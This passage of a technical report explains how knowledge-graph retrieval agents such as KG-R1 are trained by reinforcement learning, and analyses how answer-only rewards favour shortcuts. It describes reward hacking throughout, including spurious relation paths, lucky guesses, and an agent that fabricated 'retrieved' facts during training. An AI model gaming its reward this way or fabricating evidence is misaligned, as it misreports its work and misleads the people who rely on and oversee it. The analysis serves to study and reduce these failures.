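# Training language models to retrieve from knowledge graphs by reinforcement learning, and the shortcuts this can reward

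## Knowledge graphs, questions and models that retrieve

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Chicago, located in, Illinois). Researchers use reinforcement learning to train language models to look things up in these graphs. The model writes a query, reads the facts that come back, perhaps queries again, and then answers. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. The training score usually depends on whether the final answer is right. This score is easy to compute, but a model can score well without finding the facts the question requires. It can reach the right answer from the wrong facts, from something it memorised earlier, or from a fact it made up.

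### Triples, paths and questions

Freebase, the public graph used in most experiments in this field, has around 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples, according to *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023). Some questions need only one triple, and others need a chain of them. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced a retrieval agent named KG-R1, gives the example of a question asking for the capital of the US state whose largest city is Chicago. The chain goes from Chicago to Illinois by the relation "located in state", then from Illinois to Springfield by "capital of". The graph stores the second fact with Springfield first, so the chain follows that relation backwards, which is allowed.

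A relation path is the sequence of relations without the entities, and each relation in it is one hop. Following a relation path from a starting entity returns every entity at the end of the path, and there may be several. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts at Elon Musk and follows "sibling" and then "nationality", which leads through his brother Kimbal to three countries.

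Question answering over a knowledge graph means finding the set of entities that answer a question, given the graph and the entities the question mentions. One family of methods translates the question into a formal query, usually in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, and runs it. This is precise when it works, but Luo and colleagues point out that a malformed query returns nothing. The other family retrieves triples and has a language model answer from them.

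A language model can answer many questions without a graph, but the facts in its weights (its parametric memory) go out of date and can't be looked up directly. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists hallucination, stale knowledge, and complex reasoning that is hard to interpret among the problems. A graph's contents, by contrast, are "structured, explicit, and editable" (Sun, Xu and colleagues, *Think-on-Graph*, 2023). An editor can correct a triple quickly, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. The retrieved triples also let a reader trace a wrong answer back to the faulty fact.

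An example from Luo and colleagues shows how a path through the graph lets readers check an answer. The question is where to find the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. Without a graph, ChatGPT correctly named the St. Louis Cardinals but gave the stadium they used in 1946. The labelled answer is Busch Stadium. Luo and colleagues call ChatGPT's reply a hallucination, which seems harsh, since it may only have read the question differently. With the graph, the path from the championship through the team led to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, and the model had to choose. A reader who doubts its answer can see both candidates and the relation that produced them.

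The trail is useful only if the answer depends on it, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the graph has no triple for Australia's majority party. Their model retrieves the fact that Anthony Albanese is prime minister and supplies his party from memory. The answer is right and the behaviour is useful, but only one of the two facts behind it comes from the graph. When the search reaches its depth limit without finding enough, the same system answers from memory alone. Conversely, *KG2Code* (2026) notes that models sometimes retrieve the relevant facts and then give an answer that does not follow them.

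### WebQSP and CWQ

Two sets of questions dominate the experiments, and both come with Freebase queries attached.

Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, built the first, WebQuestionsSP or WebQSP. Five annotators who knew Freebase went through 5,810 questions from an older collection and wrote a SPARQL query for each one that the graph could answer. That left 4,737 questions, 3,098 for training and 1,639 for testing. A typical one is "who voiced meg on family guy?" The annotator first picks the entity to start from, the character Meg Griffin, and then the chain of relations that leads from the character through her television appearances to an actor. Finally, the annotator adds filters requiring that the series be *Family Guy* and the type of performance be voice. Later papers use chains like this one as the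 reference path, the relation path that expresses what the question asks. The queries run on the last version of Freebase, from August 2015, so an answer counts as correct if it was correct then.

ComplexWebQuestions, or CWQ, grew out of WebQSP. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, took WebQSP queries, extended them automatically, turned the results into stilted English with 687 hand-written templates, and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. The outcome was 34,689 questions of four types:

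- compositions (45%), which replace a named entity with a description of it: "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?"
- conjunctions (45%), which add a second requirement: films that star Taylor Lautner and have costumes by Nina Proctor
- superlatives (5%): which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last
- comparatives (5%): which countries bordering Mexico have an army smaller than 1,050

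Talmor and Berant concede that the mix of questions is artificial, since a program decided what to ask.

About four fifths of CWQ questions take no more than two hops, although the dataset has a reputation for long chains. Luo and colleagues find that 40.9% of its questions take one hop, 38.3% take two and 20.8% take three or more, while in WebQSP 65.5% take one hop and the rest take two. Much of CWQ's difficulty comes from the added requirements. A single relation path cannot express a conjunction, so the model has to follow one path to the Lautner films and another to the Proctor films, then keep the films found by both.

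### Scoring an answer

Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the model's top answer is correct. It leaves out every answer after the first, though by Luo and colleagues' figures nearly half of WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer. F1 takes all the answers into account. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted answers that are correct and recall R is the share of correct answers that the model predicted. Yih and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then average the scores.

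A WebQSP question about what Jamaicans speak has two labelled answers, Jamaican English and Jamaican Creole English. A model that replies only "Jamaican English" gets full credit on Hits@1, with precision 1, recall 1/2 and F1 2/3. A model that lists ten languages, including both correct ones, has recall 1 but precision 0.2, so its F1 is 1/3. If the first language it lists is wrong, it also misses on Hits@1, but it still scores on Hit, a looser measure that counts any correct answer anywhere in the list.

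The choice of measure can change a score substantially. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the prompted system Debate on Graph scores 91.2% on Hit and 66.9% on Hits@1 for the same answers to the same WebQSP questions. Papers also do not all use these names the same way. The KG-R1 paper defines Hits@1 as whether the correct answer "appears in the single search", which is vaguer than whether the top answer is correct. All of these measures score only the answer, not how the model reached it.

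### Learning from a reward

The obvious way to teach retrieval is by imitation, training the model to reproduce the right sequence of queries for each of many questions. Somebody has to write those sequences first, and *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) says that labelling the true paths to the answers of complex questions is expensive. Gao and colleagues say much the same of labelled evidence in general.

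Yih and colleagues found evidence against this. On a sample of 50 questions, one expert took an average of 21 seconds to label a query and 82 seconds to collect the answers by hand, with similar accuracy (94% and 92%). However, the questions were mostly simple, and the expert had an interface built for the job. A finished query also does not show when to look something up, what to do after a query fails, or when to stop searching.

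Reinforcement learning does not need such records. It trains a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the question and everything written and retrieved so far. The retrieval policy is the part of this rule that determines what to fetch next, or whether to stop and answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, queries, returned facts and answer. A reward function assigns each rollout a number. Training samples many rollouts, then adjusts the policy so that text from high-scoring rollouts becomes more likely and text from low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the standard for a high score.

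Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, write the goal down for a model that uses a text search engine, and the same form serves for a graph. With x for a question, y for a rollout, r for the reward, π for the policy and π_ref for a fixed reference model, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting far from the reference model. *Search-R1* uses an answer reward, meaning one that depends only on the final answer, and checks whether that answer exactly matches the labelled one. A process reward scores intermediate steps, such as whether a query was valid.

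Jin and colleagues give two reasons for using reinforcement learning. Labelled search records are hard to get at scale, and a search engine is not differentiable. Ordinary training adjusts a model by tracing an error back through every step of a calculation, which it cannot do through a search engine. Reinforcement learning only requires running the search and scoring the outcome. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains a model to reason with search without supervised data on the reasoning steps.

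The drawback is that a pure answer reward scores the rollout as a whole. If the answer is right, training reinforces every step in the rollout, including those that did not contribute to the answer. Jin and colleagues ask whether an outcome reward is enough to teach "meaningful and consistent search behaviors". As evidence that it works, they report an average relative gain over retrieval baselines of 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. These are gains in answer accuracy, so they show that the training improves answers but leave largely open whether it teaches such search behaviors.

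### Reward hacking, and four ways to say "Portuguese"

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between what the developers want, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy that training maximises. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even a right-or-wrong check on the final answer can be cheated, because it gives the same score to every route that reaches the right answer. Wang and colleagues warn that this encourages guessing, fabricated reasoning and misuse of tools.

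In an invented example, a model is asked, "What is the nationality of Ana's brother?" The graph holds three relevant triples: (Ana, sibling, Rui), (Ana, nationality, Portuguese) and (Rui, nationality, Portuguese). Rui is Ana's only sibling. If the graph also included a sister, the query would need a gender filter, similar to those in WebQSP. The correct answer is "Portuguese", and a model can produce it in at least four ways.

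| What the model does | Answer reward | Its answer if the graph made Rui Brazilian |
|---|---|---|
| Follows "sibling" to Rui, then "nationality" | 1 | Brazilian |
| Looks up Ana's own nationality | 1 | Portuguese |
| Retrieves nothing and guesses from the names | 1 | Portuguese |
| Writes out a "retrieved" fact that the graph never returned, and cites it | 1 | Portuguese |

The second row is a spurious path, one that reaches the right answer without representing what the question asks. Gao and colleagues use the same pair of relations to illustrate the problem. Since siblings usually share a nationality, the shortcut would be rewarded on most questions of this type, and training would be unlikely to remove it. Yih and colleagues described a similar problem in 2016, well before anyone trained language models in this way. When asked which songs Justin Bieber wrote, a system could choose the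 relation for an artist's tracks instead of the correct relation, the one for a composer's compositions. The two lists overlap, so the answers alone don't reliably show which relation is right.

The behavior in the fourth row has been observed in KG-R1. When an older algorithm replaced its usual training algorithm, the agent began to fabricate "retrieved" content in the expected format.

Whether all of this counts as reward hacking depends on how strict the definition is. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition by Skalse and others, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers performance on the true objective. Looking up Ana's nationality doesn't lower performance if the designers care only about questions where siblings match, but it lowers it considerably if they also want correct answers when siblings differ, as when Rui is Brazilian. The looser definition doesn't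 require settling what the designers want, so the rest of this report uses it.

### What counts as genuine reasoning

"Reasoning over the graph" is easy to claim, so it needs a meaning that an experiment could contradict. Three conditions together will serve.

The relations in the path must match the meaning of the question. For the question about Ana's brother, they are sibling, then nationality. The usual test compares the model's path with the reference path from the annotated query. A mismatch is evidence against the model but not proof, because a graph often contains several valid paths. For example, Luo and colleagues find Justin Bieber's brother by going up to a parent and down to a son, without using a "sibling" relation. A path that reached Rui through Ana's parents would also be valid.

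The answer must also depend on the retrieved facts. If someone edits the triple that gives Rui's nationality, the answer should change with it, and if someone deletes the triple, the model should not answer as though it were still there. This condition is separate from the one on paths. A model that looks up Ana's nationality depends on what it retrieves, but it has retrieved the wrong fact. A model can also follow the correct path, retrieve Rui's nationality, and then answer from memory instead.

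Finally, the skill must carry over to new questions and new graphs. A model might satisfy the other two conditions on familiar material by having learned which phrasing goes with which path. This could happen with CWQ, whose training and test questions come from the same templates, so a good score on its test split is weak evidence of a general skill. Moving to another graph is a harder test. KG-R1 allows this because its four query types retrieve only the relations or neighbours of an entity, and so run on any graph of triples. The KG-R1 paper notes that this guarantees only that the trained policy can still operate after the swap. How well it performs depends on how much the new graph resembles the old one, and must be measured by experiment.

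## How a model learns to query a graph from rewards

KG-R1 consists of one language model and one server that holds the graph. The model is Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. It plans, queries and answers by itself, whereas earlier systems such as Think-on-Graph divide this work among several prompted modules. According to the project's code page, *KG-R1*, the server runs as a separate program that the training code calls over a network address.

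### Four one-step queries

Every triple has a first entity, called the head, and a last entity, called the tail. The server accepts four kinds of query, and each covers a single step in one direction. On the small graph about Ana and her brother Rui, they work like this:

| Query | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_tail_relations(Ana)` | Relations that lead out of Ana | sibling, nationality |
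| `get_tail_entities(Ana, sibling)` | Entities that "sibling" leads to from Ana | Rui |
| `get_head_relations(Portuguese)` | Relations that lead into Portuguese | nationality |
| `get_head_entities(nationality, Portuguese)` | Entities from which "nationality" leads to Portuguese | Ana, Rui |

No query takes a whole path or a filter, so the model has to string single steps together.

A rollout begins with a prompt that describes the four queries and gives the question and the starting entities. In each turn, the model writes reasoning and then either one query or a final answer, between fixed markers. A parser extracts the query, the server runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads in the next turn. The server matches names exactly, so a query about "Barack Obamaa" returns an error message that the entity is not in the graph. The prompt includes an instruction to read such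 messages and correct the query. The loop ends when the model answers or after five turns.

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* includes a transcript of the loop on a WebQSP question about the names of Victoria Beckham's children. The model looks up the relations that lead out of her, picks the one for a person's children, and gets four names. It then uses two more queries to check the result. It looks up the relations that lead into Brooklyn Beckham, then his parents, and finds David and Victoria. It writes that all four children have these parents, although it has checked only Brooklyn, and gives the correct answer. The mistake does not affect the answer here, and the reward would not penalise it.

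For each question, the model searches a small part of Freebase, which the KG-R1 team selected by expanding up to two hops from the question's entities and from the labelled answers. This keeps the server fast and removes many irrelevant matches. But because the answers were used to build the search space, the task is easier than searching an unprepared graph.

### What the four queries can reach

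The KG-R1 paper proves that the four queries are enough to follow any path. For a path of ℓ relations, some sequence of at most ℓ + 1 queries returns the entity at its end. The proof is by induction. One query takes the first step, and if some sequence of queries reaches the second-to-last entity, one more reaches the last. Steps against the direction of a relation use the head queries instead.

The proof assumes that the model knows which relation to ask for. Usually it has to look the relations up first, so each hop takes two queries instead of one. A two-hop path then takes four queries, and the model answers on the fifth turn. A three-hop path would take six queries, which is over the limit unless the model can guess some relation names or has seen them in earlier results. Luo and colleagues found that about a fifth of CWQ questions need three hops or more. The guarantee also covers only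 one entity at the end of the path. Each entity query starts from a single entity, so a question about the nationalities of three brothers needs a separate query for each brother.

Even with unlimited turns, the guarantee would not determine which path the model takes. The first lookup on Ana returns both "sibling" and "nationality". Looking up her own nationality completes the shortcut in two queries, while the path through Rui takes at least three. The KG-R1 paper defines a valid path as any path from an entity in the question to a labelled answer, so the path from Ana straight to "Portuguese" is valid. Any preference for the path through Rui has to come from the model's earlier training or from the rewards.

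### Rewards for turns and for whole rollouts

KG-R1 gives two kinds of reward. The turn reward is a process reward for turn t:

r_t = 0.5 · v_fmt + 0.5 · v_kg + 0.5 · v_ans

The format term v_fmt checks that the turn contains both reasoning and a well-formed action. The query term v_kg checks that the query was valid and returned something. On the final turn, the answer-format term v_ans checks that the answer is in the right form. A clean query turn or a clean answer turn therefore earns 1.0. A query with a misspelt entity earns only the 0.5 for format.

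None of these terms depends on whether the query suits the question. Looking up Ana's sibling passes the query check, and so does looking up her birthplace or any other fact about her in the graph.

The global reward covers the whole rollout:

R = 1.0 · F1 + 1.0 · v_ret

The retrieval term v_ret is 1 if any labelled answer appears anywhere in the facts the server returned, and 0 otherwise.

In one CWQ transcript, the model must name the film written by Mike Jefferies that starred Nick Cannon. It retrieves two films by Jefferies, looks at Cannon's relations, and then lists four titles, of which only the first, *Goal II: Living the Dream*, is correct. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4. The retrieval term adds 1 because the correct film appeared in the retrieved facts, so the global reward would be 1.4 out of 2. Scoring only the first title would give full credit. F1 thus discourages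 the model from listing everything it has found, but the retrieval term still adds its full 1 point when the model fails to narrow down its search.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1.4 means little on its own, since on an easy question every rollout may earn 2 and on a hard one none may. Training therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout or turn scored than a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, trains a second model called the critic to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as a cheaper alternative. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make it accurate at every word when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO instead samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

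A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In this basic form, every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, so when an agent queries in several turns, the advantage doesn't distinguish the more useful queries from the less useful ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a single advantage per rollout as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to early steps that mattered.

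KG-R1 adapts a finer scheme from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The scheme samples several alternatives for each turn from the same starting point, compares them with one another, and adds discounted credit for later turns and the final answer. The comparison is fair, but the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With G samples per turn and K turns, the scheme needs G^(K−1) rollouts, or 65,536 per question for 16 samples and five turns.

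KG-R1 manages with 16. It gives each turn a combined score,

G_t = r_t + λR,

where λ sets the weight of the global reward. It then subtracts the mean score of all turns in all 16 rollouts and divides by their standard deviation. The saving comes at a price, because an opening lookup now competes with turns from quite different situations, including final answers.

This scheme distinguishes between turns less than its name suggests. All turns in a rollout share the same R, so they can differ only in the turn reward, which covers form and validity. If every turn is well-formed and valid, they all get the same advantage, and a pointless query gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. Training can still discourage pointless queries indirectly, if rollouts that contain them fail more often.

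### The objective, term by term

Once each turn has an advantage, training adjusts the policy to increase

E[ Σ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π, π_ref) ].

The sum runs over the tokens in a rollout, which are words and pieces of words. A mask excludes the text the server returned, since the model did not write it.

The ratio ρ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. It starts at 1. The objective increases if the token's probability rises when the advantage A is positive, or falls when A is negative.

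The clip keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. If ε is 0.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The minimum makes this limit one-sided, so if an update accidentally makes a good token less likely, the full ρA applies and training can still raise its probability again. The clip limits ρ but not A, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. The first update therefore still uses the whole advantage of a rollout, even when it is very large.

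The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates this penalty for each token as u − ln u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. KG-R1 gives the penalty a weight β of 0.01, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so it restrains drift less. Training takes 400 steps on four H100 processors, and each batch has 128 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 2,048 rollouts in total.

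### Taking the turn rewards away

The KG-R1 team retrained the agent without some of these parts and measured Hits@1 again.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full KG-R1 | 82.75 | 65.31 |
| No turn rewards | 69.29 | 52.03 |
| Turn rewards kept, one advantage per rollout | 79.43 | 64.05 |

Removing the turn rewards lowers scores by about 13 points on both datasets. Keeping them but averaging them into a single advantage per rollout lowers scores by 3.3 points on WebQSP and 1.3 on CWQ. Having these rewards seems to matter much more than assigning each one to the exact turn that earned it. This fits the observation that clean turns within a rollout all get the same advantage.

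The larger drop came from setting all three turn rewards to zero at once, so it does not show which of them helps. None of them measures whether a query is relevant. A plausible explanation for the drop is that a small model first has to learn to write queries the server accepts, since a rollout full of errors retrieves nothing and its final score gives little guidance. If so, the 13 points show the value of learning to use the interface and are not evidence that the model has learned to choose the relations a question calls for.

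Wei and colleagues found an even sharper effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a text search engine once and then answer trivia questions. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model ended up making no successful searches and scored 0 on exact match, while a comparable instruction-tuned model scored 0.16 without this training. Exact match rose to 0.33 when they also rewarded the search and combined all the rewards into one score per rollout, and to 0.50 when they gave each turn separate credit.

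Training with only an answer reward doesn't always collapse like this. *Search-R1* learned to search from such a reward, and in a larger comparison by Wei and colleagues, PPO with only the answer reward averaged 0.432 over seven question sets. Adding rewards for each turn, assigned by a large language model, raised the average to 0.447. The collapsed model almost never produced the required output format, so its score of zero may be partly due to answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

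### The question about Ana's brother, scored on the answer alone

In the simplest case, the answer reward is the only reward. For example, the model makes four attempts at the question "What is the nationality of Ana's brother?"

The first attempt follows the path through Rui and the second takes the shortcut through Ana's own nationality, so both reach the answer "Portuguese". The third queries the relations that lead out of Ana, ignores the result and guesses "Portuguese" from the names. The fourth makes the same query and guesses "Spanish".

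The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732.

The table compares these values with two alternatives. One adds KG-R1's retrieval reward to the answer reward. The other assumes an ideal grader that gives a reward of 1 only when both the answer and the path are right.

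| Attempt | Answer reward only | Answer plus retrieval reward | Ideal grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through Rui | +0.577 | +0.905 | +1.732 |
| Ana's own nationality | +0.577 | +0.905 | −0.577 |
| Guess after an unused query | +0.577 | −0.302 | −0.577 |
| Wrong answer | −1.732 | −1.508 | −0.577 |

With the answer reward alone, training reinforces the correct path through Rui, the shortcut, and the lucky guess equally. An ideal grader would give the shortcut and the guess lower rewards than the correct path. Adding the retrieval reward distinguishes the guess from the other two, because that attempt never retrieved "Portuguese". The shortcut still gets the same reward as the correct path, because both retrieved "Portuguese".

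This equal treatment causes most of the shortcuts in this field, and Wang, Basu and colleagues show that it holds for any group of rollouts. In a group with n₊ correct rollouts and n₋ wrong ones, every correct rollout gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and every wrong one gets −√(n₊/n₋). Nothing else about the rollout affects its advantage. They apply this result to search agents in particular because a larger search budget allows more routes to the same answer, including some with redundant or invalid searches.

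A lucky guess gets the most weight when few rollouts succeed. If one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 when half are correct. That weight is appropriate for a real discovery on a hard question, but a guess gets it too. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, add that one correct answer reached by flawed reasoning also shifts the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts the advantages of every other rollout. They cite measurements of language models in which between 3.5% and 51.8% of solutions, depending on the benchmark, contained reasoning errors even though the final answers were right.

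Training tends to strengthen whichever successful route the model already prefers, even when every correct rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, nine take the shortcut, three take the correct path through Rui and four give wrong answers. Each of the 12 rollouts with correct answers again gets +0.577, so the advantages add up to 5.2 for the shortcut and 1.7 for the correct path. If all 16 rollouts take the shortcut and answer correctly, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero, so the rewards for this question do not push the model toward either route.

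### Whether correct reasoning wins on average

There is a serious argument that things are not this bad. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO can favour correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages approach

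(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for flawed reasoning.

If α is larger than β, correct reasoning has a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning has a negative one. A lucky guess still gets credit, but guesses fail often enough that training discourages guessing overall.

The size of the effect depends on how often the flawed reasoning succeeds. Suppose correct reasoning succeeds 95% of the time and the model uses it in 30% of its rollouts. If flawed reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, the average advantages are +1.06 for correct reasoning and −0.46 for flawed. If it succeeds 90% of the time, they shrink to +0.13 and −0.05, about an eighth as large. Random guessing is closer to the 20% case, while looking up a person's own nationality in place of a sibling's is closer to the 90% case.

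Knowledge graphs can also break the assumption that α exceeds β. The correct path to Rui's nationality uses more triples than the shortcut, so a missing triple is more likely to block it, and it needs more queries when the number of turns is limited. If the shortcut succeeds more often than the correct path, the formula changes sign and training favours the shortcut. Even in a complete graph, looking up Ana's nationality always succeeds on the question about Ana, so the model can learn that this path is wrong only from other questions, in which the siblings have different nationalities. How much it learns depends on how many such questions the training set contains.

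Wen and colleagues support the theorem with experiments in mathematics. They had another language model judge the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained model did better whether they allowed it one attempt or up to 1,024. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. It applies only partly to graphs, because a wrong derivation in mathematics usually reaches the right answer less often than a shortcut through a graph does.

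Changing how GRPO computes advantages does not solve the problem by itself. Wang, Basu and colleagues propose giving every correct rollout the same fixed advantage c, however rare success is, and every wrong one −c times the ratio of correct to wrong rollouts. They report an average exact match of 37.8 for a text search agent trained this way, compared with 36.0 for *Search-R1*, but they did not measure whether its reasoning improved. In the example about Ana's brother, their formula gives the three successes c each and the failure −3c, which is the same proportion as the original advantages. The shortcut therefore still gets as much credit as the correct path.

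Shen and colleagues instead shrink all the advantages in a group according to how unreliable they expect the rewards to be. If they assumed 20% of rewards were wrong, they would multiply all four advantages in the example by about 0.38, which again leaves the successes tied. Their method helps against random errors. When they flipped 20% of the rewards in a mathematics task, ordinary GRPO learned nothing in its first 100 steps, while their method kept improving. But a shortcut that works on most questions of a given type is a systematic error, which their noise model does not cover.

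*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between correct rollouts by adding a bonus based on agreement within the group. This could penalise an isolated guess, but it would help less against a common shortcut, since nine rollouts that all look up Ana's nationality also agree with each other.

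## Other retrieval policies and what each is rewarded for

In KG-R1, the model picks one relation at a time, and its turn rewards depend only on form and validity. Other systems differ in what the model can do at each step and in what earns it reward, and both affect which shortcuts remain possible. Several also replace Freebase with a graph extracted from text, so the graph may contain errors.

### Curated and extracted graphs

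People compile and correct Freebase and Wikidata. *GRAIL* (Chang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains its agent on Freebase and on a ready-made film graph with 43,000 entities and only nine relations. *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) uses Freebase and Wikidata.

Three other systems start from documents. *Graph-R1* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract facts into a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join more than two entities. A single edge can then hold a fact such as "Ana and Rui opened a bakery in Porto", which would otherwise be split into several triples. *RouteRAG* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) and *GTA-RAG* (2026) also extract a graph, but they use it as an index for finding passages of text.

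Extraction errors can put false facts in the graph. Suppose a document mentions that Rui moved to Brazil, and the extractor records his nationality as Brazilian. A model that follows the right path to this fact answers "Brazilian" and gets no answer reward, while a model that ignores the graph and guesses "Portuguese" gets full credit. On such questions, training discourages the model from relying on what it retrieves.

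Curated graphs contain mistakes too, but these do less harm when training on WebQSP or CWQ. The labelled answers in those datasets came from running queries on Freebase, so the reference path leads to the labelled answer even where Freebase is wrong. The extracted graphs are used with datasets such as HotpotQA, whose questions and answers come from Wikipedia text, so the answer in the graph can differ from the label.

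In RouteRAG and GTA-RAG, the model reads the original passages, so an extraction error can hide a passage or bring up the wrong one, but it can't change what the passage says. GTA-RAG's training graph has about 383,000 edges for extracted relations and 748,000 that join entities with similar names or descriptions, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of them. These similarity edges reconnect an entity that appears under two names, but they may also introduce errors by connecting two different entities.

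*AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains the extractor itself. The extractor is rewarded if a language model judges that the labelled answer follows from the graph. When the graph serves as an index, the reward instead depends on the share of relevant passages that a fixed retriever finds with it.

### Who chooses the relation

GRAIL's actions are the closest to KG-R1's. "Explore entity" returns every triple that contains an entity, in either direction. "Choose relation" keeps the triples that seem relevant to the question, and "finish" passes them to a language model for the answer. Exploring Ana would return both her brother and her nationality in one step. The model then has to choose which to keep, and a reader can see its choice.

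In KG-Hopper, the model chooses only the entity, whose name it writes between two search markers while reasoning. A tool then looks up that entity's relations, keeps those closest in meaning to the question, and returns their triples. For the question about Ana's brother, the tool might well rank "nationality" above "sibling", because the question contains the word "nationality". The shortcut would then come from the tool's filtering rather than from the model's choice.

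The systems with extracted graphs accept queries in free text. Graph-R1 compares the query with both entities and whole facts, then returns the facts that rank highest on the two lists combined. RouteRAG and GTA-RAG use personalized PageRank, which starts from the nodes that match the query and spreads relevance along the edges, regularly returning to the starting nodes so that it stays near them. Both systems then give the model the highest-scoring passages. In RouteRAG, the model also chooses whether to search the passages directly, go through the graph, or combine the two, while GTA-RAG always combines them.

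A model that writes free-text queries doesn't need to know the names of relations. But it never specifies a relation path, so there is nothing to compare with a reference path. The nearest substitute is to check which documents it retrieved.

*Temp-R1* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about time, using graphs that attach a date to every triple. The model can plan, search, filter facts, rank them by date, and answer. Only the search step queries the graph. The model filters and ranks by writing text itself, so it can drop a relevant fact or add an invented one without getting an error message.

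### Rewarding only right answers, or quick ones

Temp-R1 has the simplest reward of these systems, which is 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The prompt instructs the model to begin with a plan and use only retrieved facts, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does either.

Gong and colleagues rely on the order of the training questions instead. In MULTITQ, one of their two training sets, 73% of questions are simple, and a model can often answer these correctly after a single search. They call this the "shortcut trap", because a model that gets high rewards this way has little incentive to learn anything more elaborate. They use a reverse curriculum, which begins with only the hard questions and adds the simple ones after a set number of steps, "to prevent shortcut learning on simple questions". In an appendix, they call the uneven mix of questions in MULTITQ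 ideal for studying reward hacking.

The shortcut they have in mind is stopping too early, which is narrower than following the wrong path. Their idea makes sense against early stopping, because a single search rarely settles which of several events came first after a given date, so the answer reward favours the longer procedure. In the terms of the theorem by Wen and colleagues, the curriculum selects questions on which flawed reasoning seldom succeeds. It would do much less to discourage following a wrong relation that also gives the right answer on hard questions. Gong and colleagues caution that the benefit may not extend beyond questions about time.

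KG-Hopper changes the mix of training questions in the opposite direction. It first trains on all questions, then drops the one-hop ones from the second pass, mainly for efficiency, because the model learns little from questions that nearly every rollout gets right.

RouteRAG also begins with exact match as the only reward. In a second stage, a wrong answer still earns 0, but a right one earns

R = 1 + (t_avg − t) / T,

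where t is the time the rollout spent on retrieval, t_avg is the average for the batch, and T scales both times to between 0 and 0.5. A right answer therefore always beats a wrong one, and among right answers the one with the least retrieval wins.

RouteRAG allows the model to answer without searching, which is the fastest option. Suppose four rollouts all answer "Portuguese". Three of them search, with a scaled time of 0.3 each, and the fourth guesses from the names. If the batch average is 0.2, the three searches each get a reward of 0.9 and the guess gets 1.2. With the usual GRPO normalisation, the guess has an advantage of +1.732 and the others have −0.577 each. The ideal grader in the earlier example produced the same values, but there the correct path had the +1.732. Under exact match alone, all four advantages would be zero.

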